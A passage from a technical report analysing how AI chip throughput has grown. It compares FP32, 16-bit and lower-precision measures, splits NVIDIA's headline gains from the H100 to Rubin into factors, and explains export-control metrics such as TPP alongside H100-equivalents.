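Epoch AI's 2022 study found no such gap. Across 91 GPUs with both a price and an FP16 figure, FP16 throughput per dollar doubled every 2.3 years, compared with 2.5 years for FP32, though the 95% range for FP16 was wide, at 1.7 to 3.6 years. Epoch AI suspected that AI Impacts had fitted its multiply-add trend to too few points, only nine by its count. The small sample and the new matrix units probably both contributed to the gap, because a few GPUs with matrix units at the end of a nine-point series can determine the slope.

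### Treating the matrix unit as progress

Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) deliberately included the move to matrix units. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, they fitted the same kind of line to 102 NVIDIA data-centre GPUs released between 2007 and 2025, using the rate of the fastest unit on each chip for each precision. FP16 throughput grew by 62% a year and FP32 by 51%, compared with the 36% and 28% that they attribute to Epoch AI.

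They argue that general-purpose cores and matrix units compete for the same silicon. A maker that shrinks one to enlarge the other has not made a worse chip, but a series that tracks only the unit that shrank will understate what buyers get. They also object to the range of chips in Epoch AI's data, which gives rarely used products as much weight as the NVIDIA chips that do most AI work.

The argument holds for what a buyer could do with each generation of chip, but the 62% figure has two problems as a measure of growth at fixed precision. First, NVIDIA's GPUs had no FP16 circuits before 2016, so Del Sozzo and colleagues use FP32 rates for the earlier chips. Their FP16 series starts in FP32 on general-purpose cores and ends in FP16 on matrix units. Second, their FP32 series makes a similar jump in 2020, when TF32 arrived, because they count TF32 as FP32.

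Without the jump, growth would be roughly 40% a year instead of 62%. Growth of 62% a year for 18 years multiplies throughput by about 6,000. On the H100, 16-bit matrix arithmetic is 15 times as fast as FP32 on general-purpose cores, and dividing 6,000 by 15 leaves a factor of 400 over the same period. This calculation uses only the end points, while a fitted line depends on every data point, so the true adjustment could be a few percentage points larger or smaller. The adjustment still removes most of the disagreement with Epoch AI.

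### Which chips to include

Epoch AI includes a chip in its database if developers have used it to train a notable model, or if it is clearly built for machine learning. Many chips that meet these criteria were not designed to be fast. NVIDIA's L4, a small low-power card from 2023, performs 120 trillion 16-bit matrix operations per second, no more than the V100 did in 2017. The H20 is limited to 150 trillion because NVIDIA designed it to comply with US export rules. Both chips lower the measured growth rate, though neither shows that the technology had slowed.

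Fitting only the best chips avoids this. Throughput for 16-bit matrix operations grew 44% a year from the V100 of 2017, at 125 trillion per second, to Blackwell Ultra, at 2,500 trillion, compared with 33% a year for all 59 chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues also found a higher FP16 growth rate, 69% instead of 62%, when they chose one top GPU for each year.

In Epoch AI's 2022 data, the difference is reversed. The table gives doubling times in years for FP32. The best GPUs are those with the highest value in each month, and both measures cover the same number of chips.

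| Group | GPUs | Throughput | Throughput per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 470 | 2.31 | 2.46 |
| Used in machine-learning research | 26 | 2.00 | 2.07 |
| Best of each month | 57 | 2.69 | 2.95 |

The best chips do not consistently improve faster or slower than the average. When they improve more slowly, the weaker chips must be catching up, which seems to have happened among the consumer cards that made up much of the 2022 list. In data centres the gap has widened, because makers have kept selling small cards while the largest chips have grown.

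Machine-learning researchers may have moved to more expensive GPUs as their budgets grew, which would raise the slope in the middle row even if the hardware on sale stayed the same. Epoch AI thought this explanation likely and preferred its estimate for all GPUs, in which throughput per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years. The same caution applies to its later estimate that the chips used in training runs became 41% faster each year. Epoch AI also has a newer price series built on chip sales, but it combines several formats.

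### Chip, die, watt or dollar

The amount of silicon in a chip varies. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips contain two large dies, and the H100 has one. Del Sozzo and colleagues count a multi-die product as a single GPU, as most databases do, and NVIDIA sold a few such products long before Blackwell, including the K80 in 2014. Maximum power has also risen, from 700 watts for the H100 to 1,400 for Blackwell Ultra. The table shows how these changes affect growth in dense 16-bit matrix throughput, measured in trillions of operations per second.

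| Unit | H100, September 2022 | Blackwell Ultra, August 2025 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per chip | 989 | 2,500 | 37% |
| Per die | 989 | 1,250 | 8% |
| Per watt | 1.4 | 1.8 | 8% |

Almost all of the gain per chip at this precision came from using twice as much silicon and twice as much power. A buyer with a limited number of server slots gains the full 37% a year, but one whose data centre has no spare power gains only 8%. Three years is a short period, and the gap is narrower over longer ones. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that, for the top GPUs of each year since 2007, FP16 performance grew 69% a year per chip and 55% a year per watt.

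The unit also changes which chips count as leaders. Rahman's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* reports that Meta's MTIA is the most efficient accelerator in 16-bit matrix arithmetic, at up to 2.1 trillion operations per second per watt. Yet the second version of MTIA has less than a fifth of the H100's total throughput. Rahman finds that the energy efficiency of leading chips doubles every two years, faster than the three years in Epoch AI's 2023 study, which counted only FP32 operations and so left out matrix units.

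Throughput per dollar is often the most useful measure for someone planning a purchase, and the hardest to determine. Large customers negotiate prices in private, and Del Sozzo and colleagues left out about a third of their GPUs because they had no price for them. For the rest, FP16 throughput grew 62% a year per chip but only 41% a year per dollar, because launch prices rose 15% a year.

Different studies also use different prices. Del Sozzo and colleagues do not adjust theirs for inflation. Epoch AI's 2023 study used inflation-adjusted launch prices where it could find them. For chips available only by rental, it estimated prices from Google's cloud rates, assuming that 40% was profit. Epoch AI now divides the price of a complete eight-GPU NVIDIA server by eight and adjusts the result with a price index for the data industry. AI Impacts' FP32 estimate was 12.5 years using launch prices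 and 17 using shop prices, though part of that gap came from different starting dates.

### The case against FP32

Marius Hobbhahn, who co-wrote Epoch AI's 2022 study, later doubted its choice of format. "FP32 is just not the right thing to look at in modern ML", Hobbhahn wrote, because it leaves out matrix units and shorter formats. Hobbhahn and the other co-authors had known this at the time. Hobbhahn still thought the study was accurate in a narrow technical sense, but worried that readers without a background in machine learning had drawn the wrong lesson from it, and that it should have stressed this limitation more. The study had led Hobbhahn to believe that computing power was growing more slowly than people thought, but after reconsidering, Hobbhahn judged that effective growth was probably faster than Moore's law.

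From the H100 to Blackwell Ultra, FP32 throughput on general-purpose cores rose from 67 to 80 trillion operations per second, or about 6% a year, while 16-bit matrix throughput rose by 37% a year. A chart of FP32 throughput over the past three years therefore mostly reflects NVIDIA's decision to give FP32 less priority.

Comparing chips only at FP32 can also lead to choosing the wrong one for lower-precision work. In Epoch AI's 2023 data, AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX, a consumer graphics card, had the most FP32 throughput per dollar, but NVIDIA's RTX 4090 was about ten times as cost-effective for work that can run in INT4.

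People still use FP32 because it allows comparisons over many years. Almost every GPU since 2006 has an FP32 figure, whereas 16-bit matrix figures begin in 2017. Our World in Data (2025) charts GPU throughput per dollar in FP32 and explains that using one format "ensures consistent comparisons across different hardware".

The case for fixing the format is stronger when projecting a trend forward. A chip maker can go from 32 bits to 16, then to 8 and to 4, but it can take each step only once, and few steps remain below 4 bits. Adding a matrix unit also happens once. Growth within a format comes from more transistors, better circuits, larger packages and more power. These changes have limits too, but makers have repeated them generation after generation. Del Sozzo and colleagues also think bit widths cannot plausibly keep shrinking.

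This reply is an argument for fixing the format, while Hobbhahn objects to which format is fixed. A 16-bit matrix series largely addresses both points, because it keeps the format and the unit the same throughout and measures arithmetic that developers use to train models. In Epoch AI's data, it grows by 33% a year. With only 59 chips over eight years, the 95% range is about 22% to 44%, and even that range treats the many versions of the V100 and A100 as independent evidence. Some of the growth may also come from makers moving chip area away from FP32 and FP64, which they cannot do indefinitely.

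## Splitting headline gains into precision, architecture and silicon

Measuring every chip in one format takes precision out of a growth rate, but it doesn't show how much precision added to the headline figure. To find out, an analyst has to split the headline gain into factors. Suppose a new chip runs twice as fast as an old one because its numbers are half as long, and three times as fast again because it has three times as many arithmetic units. It is then six times as fast overall. The factors multiply, so neither has an obvious percentage of the total, but their logarithms add:

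ln 6 = ln 2 + ln 3, or 1.79 = 0.69 + 1.10

Shorter numbers account for 0.69 / 1.79, or 39% of the gain, and extra units for 61%. For a total gain *F* that is the product of factors *f*_1, *f*_2 and so on, the rule is

share of factor *i* = ln *f*_i / ln *F*

A source's share is the fraction of the doublings it supplies. A thousandfold gain is about ten doublings, so a source that contributes a factor of 16, or four doublings, has a share of about 40%. A change that slows the chip has a negative share.

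### A thousandfold gain in ten years

NVIDIA's chief scientist, Bill Dally, has published factors of this kind for the company's own chips. In *Hardware for Deep Learning*, a talk at the Hot Chips conference, Dally (2023) charted seven chips on an axis labelled "Int 8 TOPS", though only the later chips use 8-bit numbers.

| Chip | Trillion operations per second | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
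| K20X | 3.94 | FP32, general-purpose cores |
| M40 | 6.84 | FP32, general-purpose cores |
| P100 | 21.2 | FP16, general-purpose cores |
| V100 | 125 | FP16, matrix units |
| Quadro RTX 8000 | 261 | INT8, matrix units |
| A100 | 1,248 | INT8, matrix units, sparse |
| H100 | 4,000 | FP8 or INT8, matrix units, sparse |

The last figure is 1,015 times the first. A thousandfold gain in ten years means doubling every year, a pace that NVIDIA calls "Huang's law" after its chief executive, Jensen Huang. The magazine IEEE Spectrum coined the name and a Wall Street Journal column popularized it, according to *Heeding Huang's Law* (Merritt, 2023), a post on NVIDIA's blog. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* puts the law at one doubling every 1.08 years, or growth of about 90% a year.

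Dally attributes a factor of about 16 to number representation, 12.5 to complex instructions, 2.5 to the manufacturing process and 2 to sparsity. These factors multiply to 1,000, and their shares on a logarithmic scale are 40%, 37%, 13% and 10%. Dally told the audience that "the biggest gain we got was from better number representation" (StatNano, 2023). A complex instruction is a single command that starts many multiply-adds at once, which is how programs use matrix units. The process factor covers the move from 28-nanometre to 5-nanometre manufacturing.

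Excluding gains from number representation and sparsity leaves a factor of about 31 (12.5 × 2.5), or 41% a year. This matches the pace of Moore's law only by coincidence, since Dally credits most of the remaining gain to instructions.

### Sixteen or four

Moving from FP32 to INT8 or FP8 cuts the number of bits by a factor of 4, but Dally credits the change with a 16-fold gain. He does not derive this figure in his slides. It matches the rule that a multiplier's size grows with the square of its input length, but the published rates for the H100's matrix units rise only by a factor of 4 from TF32 to INT8.

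The Next Platform's *A Peek Into The Future Of AI Inference At Nvidia* (2023), which covers a talk Dally gave five months earlier, attributes a factor of 4 to the same change of format. It keeps the factor of 2.5 for process and clock speed, which leaves a factor of 100 for everything else, including sparsity.

NVIDIA also counted halving the bits as a factor of 2, rather than the 4 given by the square rule, when it explained how the H100 reached about six times the A100's peak. It listed 22% more processor blocks, twice the work per block, another doubling from FP8 and clocks about 1.3 times as fast, which multiply to 6.3.

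An updated version of Dally's slides, which the US National Academies host, mixes the two rules. It extends the chart to the B200, at 20,000 trillion operations per second, a 5,000-fold gain in 12 years. The factor for number representation rises from 16 to 32 with FP4. The square rule would give 64 for an eightfold cut in bits, so Dally's factor for the last halving follows the published rate.

The H100's published rates give another way to split the thousandfold gain. Its general-purpose FP32 rate is 17 times the K20X's. Its general-purpose cores run FP16 twice as fast as FP32, at 134 trillion operations per second according to Lockwood's online notes on the chip. Its matrix units run FP16 7.4 times as fast as those cores, INT8 doubles that rate, and sparsity doubles it again. The table compares the results, with shares in brackets.

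| Source of gain | Dally | The Next Platform | Published H100 rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter numbers | 16 (40%) | 4 (20%) | 4 (20%) |
| Instructions, matrix units and other design | 12.5 (37%) | 100 (67%) | 7.4 (29%) |
| Process and clock speed | 2.5 (13%) | 2.5 (13%) | – |
| Sparsity | 2 (10%) | in the 100 | 2 (10%) |
| FP32 speed of general-purpose cores | – | – | 17 (41%) |

If shorter numbers supplied a factor of 4 rather than 16, they and sparsity together supplied a factor of 8. The rest of the thousandfold gain is then 125, or 62% a year instead of 41%. Much of that remainder still comes from the one-time addition of matrix units. With both the format and the unit held fixed, general-purpose cores improved by a factor of 17, or 33% a year.

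The two factors apply to different situations. Someone who already owns an H100 gains a factor of 4 by switching a program from TF32 to INT8. Someone designing a new chip would probably gain more than that by choosing 8-bit arithmetic over FP32. A true FP32 matrix unit would need multipliers several times as large as those for TF32, whose mantissa is as short as FP16's, so it would probably run slower than the TF32 unit. The gain should still be less than 16, because wiring, storage and running totals shrink less than multipliers do.

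Dally's factor of 2.5 for process raises a similar question. Merritt contrasts it with the era when smaller transistors supplied most of the progress. But at the rate Epoch AI measured for AI chips, transistor counts multiply by about 11 in ten years. Smaller transistors make room for more arithmetic units, and Dally must be counting most of those units under another factor. Assigning 11 to transistors, 4 to shorter numbers and 2 to sparsity leaves about 11 for instructions, close to Dally's 12.5. Part of his 16 for shorter numbers may therefore reflect additional transistors.

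### Why the order matters

Even with perfect data, the shares would depend on the order in which the analyst introduces the changes. Dally's slides contain enough information for an example. On the 45-nanometre process used for Dally's energy figures, fetching and decoding an instruction and its inputs takes about 30 picojoules. A single FP16 multiply-add takes only 1.5, so the overhead is 20 times the useful work. One matrix instruction does 110 picojoules of arithmetic for the same 30 of overhead, which works out to about 0.4 picojoules of overhead per multiply-add. (Dally lists the overhead as 2,000% in the first case and 22% in the second, but the second percentage is a share of total energy. As a share of the arithmetic, like the first, it would be 27%.)

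An FP32 multiplication and addition together take 4.6 picojoules. If the overhead stays the same in both formats, and a matrix instruction performs equally many multiply-adds in each, the total energy per multiply-add in picojoules is:

| Format | One multiply-add per instruction | Matrix instruction |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 34.6 | 5.0 |
| FP16 | 31.5 | 1.9 |

Going from the top left to the bottom right cuts energy by a factor of 18. If the format changes first, shorter numbers contribute a factor of only 1.1, because overhead dominates, and their share of the gain is 3%. If matrix instructions come first, shorter numbers contribute a factor of 2.6 and their share is 33%. The average share over both orders, known as the Shapley value, is 18%. A factor as large as Dally's 16 is plausible only once matrix instructions have removed most of the overhead, so part of that factor is due to them.

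### Average speed-ups over FP32

Epoch AI divides each chip's rate in a newer format by the same chip's FP32 rate to avoid comparing chips from different years. Its 2023 report gives the average of these ratios over the chips that had them, and its later page gives new averages based on overall performance trends. The last two columns show individual chips for comparison.

| Format | 2023 average | Later average | H100 | Blackwell Ultra |
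|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF32 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 15 |
| FP16 or BF16 on matrix units | 8 | 11 | 15 | 31 |
| INT8 | 13 | 13 | 30 | 2 |
| INT4 | 18 | – | – | – |

Epoch AI's 2023 report equates these average speed-ups with 3 to 9 years of ordinary progress. At the report's own doubling time of 2.3 years, a 5-fold gain takes 5.3 years and an 18-fold gain takes 9.6, so the range should be about 5 to 10 years.

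Much of each speed-up comes from the move to matrix units rather than from shorter numbers. In the 2023 report, the step from FP32 to TF32 accounts for 63% of the average INT8 speed-up on a log scale. Going from TF32 to FP16 multiplies speed by about 1.6, and going from FP16 to INT8 multiplies it by about 1.6 again. Both gains are smaller than the doubling on the H100, but comparisons between the averages are rough because they cover different sets of chips.

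Epoch AI recognizes that bit width is only one cause of the gains. Its report also lists special instructions for matrix multiplication, data compression in hardware, and the removal of unneeded data buffers in the A100. Epoch AI excluded chips that were no faster in the shorter format, reasoning that they lacked dedicated support for it. The averages therefore cover only chips designed for short formats, and would be lower for AI chips in general.

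The ratios also depend on how much silicon a maker gives to FP32. From the H100 to Blackwell Ultra, the 16-bit ratio doubled even though the number of bits stayed the same, because FP32 throughput barely changed. The INT8 ratio fell to 2 because Nvidia cut INT8 capacity.

On its later page, Epoch AI attributes "about half" of the overall improvement since the new formats arrived to the formats and matrix units together. A logarithmic split gives a similar share. FP32 throughput grows 28% a year in Epoch AI's data, or by a factor of 7.2 over the eight years from 2017 to 2025. Combined with that growth, a speed-up of 6 to 13 from the formats and matrix units accounts for 48% to 56% of the total gain. These shares apply only to periods of about eight years. Over 16 years of the same FP32 growth, a single speed-up of 11 would account for 38% of the gain, compared with 55% over eight.

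### From the H100 to Rubin

NVIDIA's newest generation, Rubin, shows how much the choice of figures can change a growth rate. NVIDIA's June 2026 data sheet lists the rates for one Rubin GPU and marks each as dense or sparse. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference*, deliveries were due to begin in autumn 2026, about four years after the H100's release. The table gives rates in trillions of operations per second and growth over those four years.

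| Comparison | H100 | Rubin | Growth factor | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16, dense | 989 | 4,000 | 4.0 | 42% |
| FP8, dense | 1,979 | 17,500 | 8.8 | 72% |
| Fastest dense format (FP8, then NVFP4) | 1,979 | 35,000 | 17.7 | 105% |
| Dense FP8, then sparse NVFP4 | 1,979 | 50,000 | 25.3 | 124% |
| Fastest sparse format (FP8, then NVFP4) | 3,958 | 50,000 | 12.6 | 89% |
| FP32, general-purpose | 67 | 130 | 1.9 | 18% |
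| FP64, general-purpose | 34 | 33 | 0.97 | −1% |
| INT8, dense | 1,979 | 250 | 0.13 | −40% |

BF16 throughput doubles every two years, close to Epoch AI's trend of 36% a year for 16-bit arithmetic. Throughput appears to double every ten months when comparing the H100's dense FP8 rate with Rubin's sparse NVFP4 rate. INT8 throughput fell to about an eighth of its 2022 level, and NVIDIA's current product page no longer lists it. That page also lists memory bandwidth as 19.2 trillion bytes per second, down from 22 trillion in the data sheet, but its peak rates for the other formats match the data sheet's.

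The sparse figure is harder to interpret for Rubin than for the H100, where it was always double the dense one. On Rubin it is only 1.43 times as large, and the zeros come from a different source. To use sparsity on the H100, developers normally remove half of a network's weights in advance. In an example from NVIDIA's description of the Rubin architecture, the chip creates the zeros while the model runs. The example concerns attention, the step in which a language model calculates how relevant each earlier piece of text is to the current one. Rubin can compute all of these scores, keep two out of every four, and skip the rest in later calculations. This saves work only in attention, and the rest of the model still runs at the dense rate unless it has suitable zeros too.

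NVIDIA mixes dense and sparse rates in its own comparisons. A table in its technical introduction to Rubin lists NVFP4 inference at 10 quadrillion operations per second for Blackwell and 50 quadrillion for Rubin. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* repeats this as a fivefold improvement. Blackwell's 10 quadrillion is a dense rate, and its sparse rate is 20 quadrillion, the figure Dally uses for the B200. The improvement is 3.5-fold between dense rates and 2.5-fold between sparse ones.

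Even though the precision is fixed, a chart of FP64 matrix rates that includes NVIDIA's Rubin would partly track the growth of low-precision hardware. For multiplying matrices, NVIDIA lists Rubin at 400 trillion operations per second in FP32 and 200 trillion in FP64, compared with 67 trillion for the H100 in either format. Rubin reaches these rates by emulation, in which software splits each long number into shorter pieces, multiplies the pieces on low-precision matrix units and combines the results. With emulation included, FP64 matrix throughput grew 31% a year from the H100 to Rubin, although the circuits that perform FP64 arithmetic directly got slightly slower.

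### Dies, transistors and watts

A Rubin GPU is also much bigger than an H100. The H100 is a single die of 814 square millimetres with 80 billion transistors. Rubin has two compute dies, each about as large as chipmaking equipment can print, and 336 billion transistors in all. TSMC makes it on a 3-nanometre process, a generation after the H100's.

Power is less certain. The H100's maximum is 700 watts, and NVIDIA assumes 1,800 watts per Rubin GPU in one performance comparison in its data sheet. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* cites an unofficial report from the bank KeyBanc that NVIDIA raised the limit to 2,300 watts. The table shows annual growth after each adjustment, using both power figures for Rubin.

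| Comparison | Per chip | Per die | Per transistor | Per watt, at 1,800 W | Per watt, at 2,300 W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16, dense | 42% | 19% | −1% | 12% | 5% |
| FP8, dense | 72% | 45% | 20% | 36% | 28% |
| Fastest dense format | 105% | 72% | 43% | 62% | 52% |
| Dense FP8, then sparse NVFP4 | 124% | 89% | 57% | 77% | 67% |

BF16 throughput grew no faster than the number of transistors. Both roughly quadrupled, and the second die accounted for half of that increase on a log scale. A buyer who runs BF16 programs and has no spare power gains between 5% and 12% a year, depending on which power figure is right. The columns are alternative adjustments. More transistors generally use more power, so subtracting both effects would remove some of the same growth twice.

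We can use these figures to split the 25-fold gain from the H100's dense FP8 rate to Rubin's sparse NVFP4 rate into the factors in the table. Each factor is a ratio of published numbers.

| Source of gain | Factor | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Second die | 2.0 | 21% |
| More transistors on each die | 2.1 | 23% |
| BF16 throughput per transistor | 0.96 | −1% |
| FP8 speeding up more than BF16 | 2.2 | 24% |
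| Switch from FP8 to NVFP4 | 2.0 | 21% |
| Counting skipped operations | 1.4 | 11% |

More silicon accounts for 44% of the gain and the switch to NVFP4 for 21%. The 24% for FP8 is harder to classify because FP8 runs 4.4 times as fast as BF16 on Rubin, but only twice as fast on the H100. NVIDIA says it doubled the work that Rubin's matrix units do per clock cycle, yet the BF16 rate per chip is only 1.6 times Blackwell Ultra's, while the FP8 rate is 3.5 times. NVIDIA's design favoured the shorter formats, as it did with the extra FP4 capacity in the B300.

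An analyst could count this extra speed as architecture, since the number of bits in FP8 did not change, which would make precision's share 21%. Counting it as precision raises the share to 46%. The second choice is better for measuring how much a program gains without moving to a lower-precision format, because a program that stays in BF16 gets none of the extra speed.

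## Combining number formats into a single measure

Splitting a gain into factors works for one pair of chips at a time. A government that limits chip exports, or an analyst who adds up the computing capacity of millions of different chips, needs a single number for each chip. To get one, they have to decide how many 8-bit operations a 16-bit operation counts as.

Most answers depend only on bit width, and one formula covers several of them:

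score = *P* × *n*^*k*

Here *P* is a chip's dense peak throughput in one format, *n* is the number of bits in that format, and the exponent *k* sets how heavily bit width counts. A chip that supports several formats gets the highest of its scores. This report treats the measures as one family, but the agencies and researchers who use them define each one separately.

Operations in different formats can be combined by weighting each one by its bit width raised to a power *k*. With *k* = 0, all operations count equally, as they do in headline growth figures. With *k* = 1, a 16-bit operation counts as two 8-bit operations. This weighting gives total processing performance (TPP), the measure used in US export rules. With *k* = 2, a 16-bit operation counts as four 8-bit operations, which is roughly the ratio between the sizes of the multiplier circuits they need.

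The table applies all three exponents to the H100 and Rubin, starting from NVIDIA's dense rates in trillions of operations per second.

| Chip and format | *k* = 0 | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, FP64 on matrix units | 67 | 4,288 | 274,432 |
| H100, BF16 | 989 | 15,824 | 253,184 |
| H100, FP8 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 126,656 |
| Rubin, BF16 | 4,000 | 64,000 | 1,024,000 |
| Rubin, FP8 | 17,500 | 140,000 | 1,120,000 |
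| Rubin, NVFP4 | 35,000 | 140,000 | 560,000 |
| Ratio of the highest scores | 17.7 | 8.8 | 4.1 |

One Rubin is therefore worth about 18, 9 or 4 H100s.

Halving the number of bits raises a chip's score only if throughput rises by a factor of more than 2^*k*. Any increase is enough when *k* = 0, but throughput has to more than double when *k* = 1 and more than quadruple when *k* = 2. Chipmakers usually double throughput when they halve the number of bits, so most chips have nearly the same TPP in several formats.

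TPP also equals the number of bits, in trillions, that enter the chip's multipliers each second, because each multiply-add counts as two operations and takes two *n*-bit inputs. TPP changes little between formats on most chips because their data paths have fixed widths.

The version with *k* = 2 measures multiplier circuitry instead. It gives the right ratios for BF16, FP8 and FP4, whose multiplications take 64, 16 and 4 one-bit products. It underweights FP64, which takes 44 times as many products as BF16 but gets only 16 times the weight. It also leaves out adders, wiring and storage.

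### Total processing performance in US export rules

The official definition of TPP comes from the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule that tightened restrictions on selling advanced chips to China and some other countries. The bureau is part of the Commerce Department. Its formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

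MacTOPS is the chip's peak number of multiply-adds per second, in trillions. The factor of 2 follows the data-sheet convention of counting each multiply-add as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the maker's advertised rate. Without the factor, exporters who used the advertised rate as MacTOPS would get twice the intended score.

The bit length is that of the longest input to the multiplication, so keeping the running total in 32 bits does not raise the score. For chips that list both sparse and dense rates, only the dense rate counts. If a chip's formats give different values, the highest one applies.

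The main threshold is a TPP of 4,800, which a chip reaches with 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second or 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The H100's TPP is more than three times the threshold. A second test prevents makers from avoiding the threshold by selling several small chips instead of a large one. It uses density, which is TPP divided by die area in square millimetres, and covers data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. A less restricted tier starts at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2.

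Makers design chips to fit such limits. NVIDIA's H20 performs about 150 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of about 2,400, where the lower tier begins. If its die is as large as the H100's, its density is about 2.9, also below the relevant limit. Still, the US government banned H20 exports to China in April 2025, according to Epoch AI.

Taking the highest score over all formats means that a gain in one format can raise a chip's TPP, while losses in the others never lower it. NVIDIA's B200 has a TPP of 40,000 whether measured in BF16, FP8 or FP4. The B300 reaches 60,000 only because its FP4 is faster, and it is slower than the B200 in INT8 and FP64. That figure counts NVFP4 as 4 bits. Counting it as 4.5 bits, to include the block scale, would give 67,500.

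The rule also requires exporters to add up the TPP of all processing units on a chip. Read literally, this could include the H100's general-purpose cores, which would add 2,144 (67 × 32), or 14%, to the chip's TPP, but published values seem to cover only the matrix units. For example, *BIS Reverses Course*, a post by the data-centre services company Introl, gives a TPP of 15,832 for the H200, an H100 with more memory.

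CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, examined more than 900 AI chip products and found that data sheets for central processing units (CPUs) rarely list the rate that the formula needs. Where the rate was missing, CSET multiplied operations per core per cycle by the number of cores and the clock speed. The bureau had not specified whether to use the base clock or the faster boost clock, so CSET had to choose. It used the data type that gave the highest TPP. By this method, 13 of Intel's Xeon data-centre CPUs may need an expedited licence for export to China. Tachyum and Tesla do publish the rate, and three Tachyum CPUs and Tesla's D1 chip may need a full licence. CSET thinks the bureau probably never meant to control CPUs.

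TPP remains central to US policy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review of exports to China for chips with a TPP below 21,000. Previously, the bureau presumed it would refuse them. AMD's MI325X is just under the limit, with a TPP of 20,800 by Introl's calculation, and the H200 is well under it. The chips must also have less than 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, which TPP does not measure.

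Because TPP values can be added, regulators can also use them to limit whole shipments. Licence applicants must add up the TPP of all the chips in a product, according to a copy of the rules on CustomsMobile, which republishes customs regulations. A rack of 72 B300s has a total TPP of 4.32 million. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)*, issued in January 2025, set a yearly limit of 26.9 million TPP per buyer for exports without an individual licence. That is enough for 1,699 H100s, 672 B200s, 448 B300s or 192 Rubins. A buyer who runs only FP8 programs gets the same throughput from a B300 as from a B200, but could import a third fewer B300s under this limit.

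### Two older official measures

US officials weighted operations by word length long before TPP. For more than a decade, they controlled computer exports using Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). *Category 4*, the computer chapter of an older US control list, sets the main threshold at 6,500 MTOPS.

Calculating CTP took three steps. The exporter worked out the operating rate of each computing element, multiplied it by a word-length adjustment, and added up the results. The adjustment for numbers of *n* bits was:

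*L* = 1/3 + *n*/96

A 64-bit operation had a weight of 1, a 32-bit operation 0.67, a 16-bit operation 0.5 and an 8-bit operation 0.42. The formula would give a 4-bit operation 0.375. Additional processors counted for 75% as much as the first if they shared memory, and as little as 30% in large systems without shared memory.

CTP weights short operations much more heavily than TPP does because of the fixed third. Between 64 and 32 bits, its weights behave like the family formula with *k* at about 0.6, and between 8 and 4 bits like *k* at about 0.15. Using only the weights and not CTP's other rules, the H100 scores 825 in FP8 and Rubin scores 13,125 in NVFP4. One Rubin then equals 16 H100s, close to the result when all operations count equally.

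CTP was dropped partly because it gave too much credit to short operations. By the 2000s, cheap processors had instructions for performing many short operations at once, mainly for sound and video. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that counting these operations overstated the scientific capability of ordinary computers by up to a factor of two. CTP also failed to distinguish ordinary machines from vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a long list of numbers and mattered more for national security.

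The replacement, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), counts only additions and multiplications on floating-point numbers of 64 bits or more:

APP = *W*_1 × *R*_1 + *W*_2 × *R*_2 + …

Here *R*_i is the peak 64-bit rate of processor *i*, in trillions of operations per second. The weight *W*_i is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others, which roughly reflects how the two types performed on real applications. The threshold rose from 0.75 in 2006 to 70 by 2023. AMD (2026) still publishes APP values for its server processors, the highest of which is 5.391.

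Rubin's APP score is about half that of an H100. Its circuits perform 33 trillion FP64 operations per second, compared with 67 trillion on the H100's matrix units, and APP's weights cancel out if both chips belong to the same class. If emulated FP64 were included, Rubin would score three times as high as an H100. APP suits simulations that need 64-bit arithmetic. When the US government turned to AI chips, it went back to a measure that includes lower-precision operations.

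### H100-equivalents

Regulators can work with abstract units, but most readers find a familiar chip easier to picture. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of how many AI chips each maker has sold, therefore expresses computing capacity in H100-equivalents:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × dense 8-bit rate ÷ H100's dense 8-bit rate

Epoch AI measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, based on 8-bit operations per second. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI chose the H100 because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, and 8-bit formats because it believes they are now widely used for running models and for training at major AI companies.

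Epoch AI acknowledges that using another bit width, or TPP, could give different ratios between chips, but adds that "in most cases this choice does not matter", since halving the bit width usually doubles throughput. The table shows whether this holds for four NVIDIA chips, using dense rates.

| Chip | H100s, by BF16 | H100s, by 8-bit rate | H100s, by TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
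| B200 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| B300 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Rubin | 4.0 | 8.8 | 8.8 |

The statement holds for the A100 and the B200, but not for the two newest chips. A million Rubins are equivalent to 8.8 million H100s for FP8 programs and 4.0 million for BF16 programs. As Rubin replaces older chips, estimates of total computing capacity will depend more and more on which format is used.

Even "8-bit" is ambiguous, because Epoch AI accepts either FP8 or INT8. The two formats run at the same speed on the H100 and the B200, but on the B300, FP8 is 30 times as fast as INT8. A B300 is therefore worth 2.5 H100s in FP8 and 0.08 in INT8. Using the faster format avoids this absurdly low figure, but hides the slowdown for anyone with INT8 programs.

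### Performance per dollar of the chips people buy

Epoch AI uses TPP, not H100-equivalents, in a price series that it published in August 2026. Unlike a line fitted to a list of chips, the series gives each chip a weight based on its sales. For each quarter, Epoch AI calculates:

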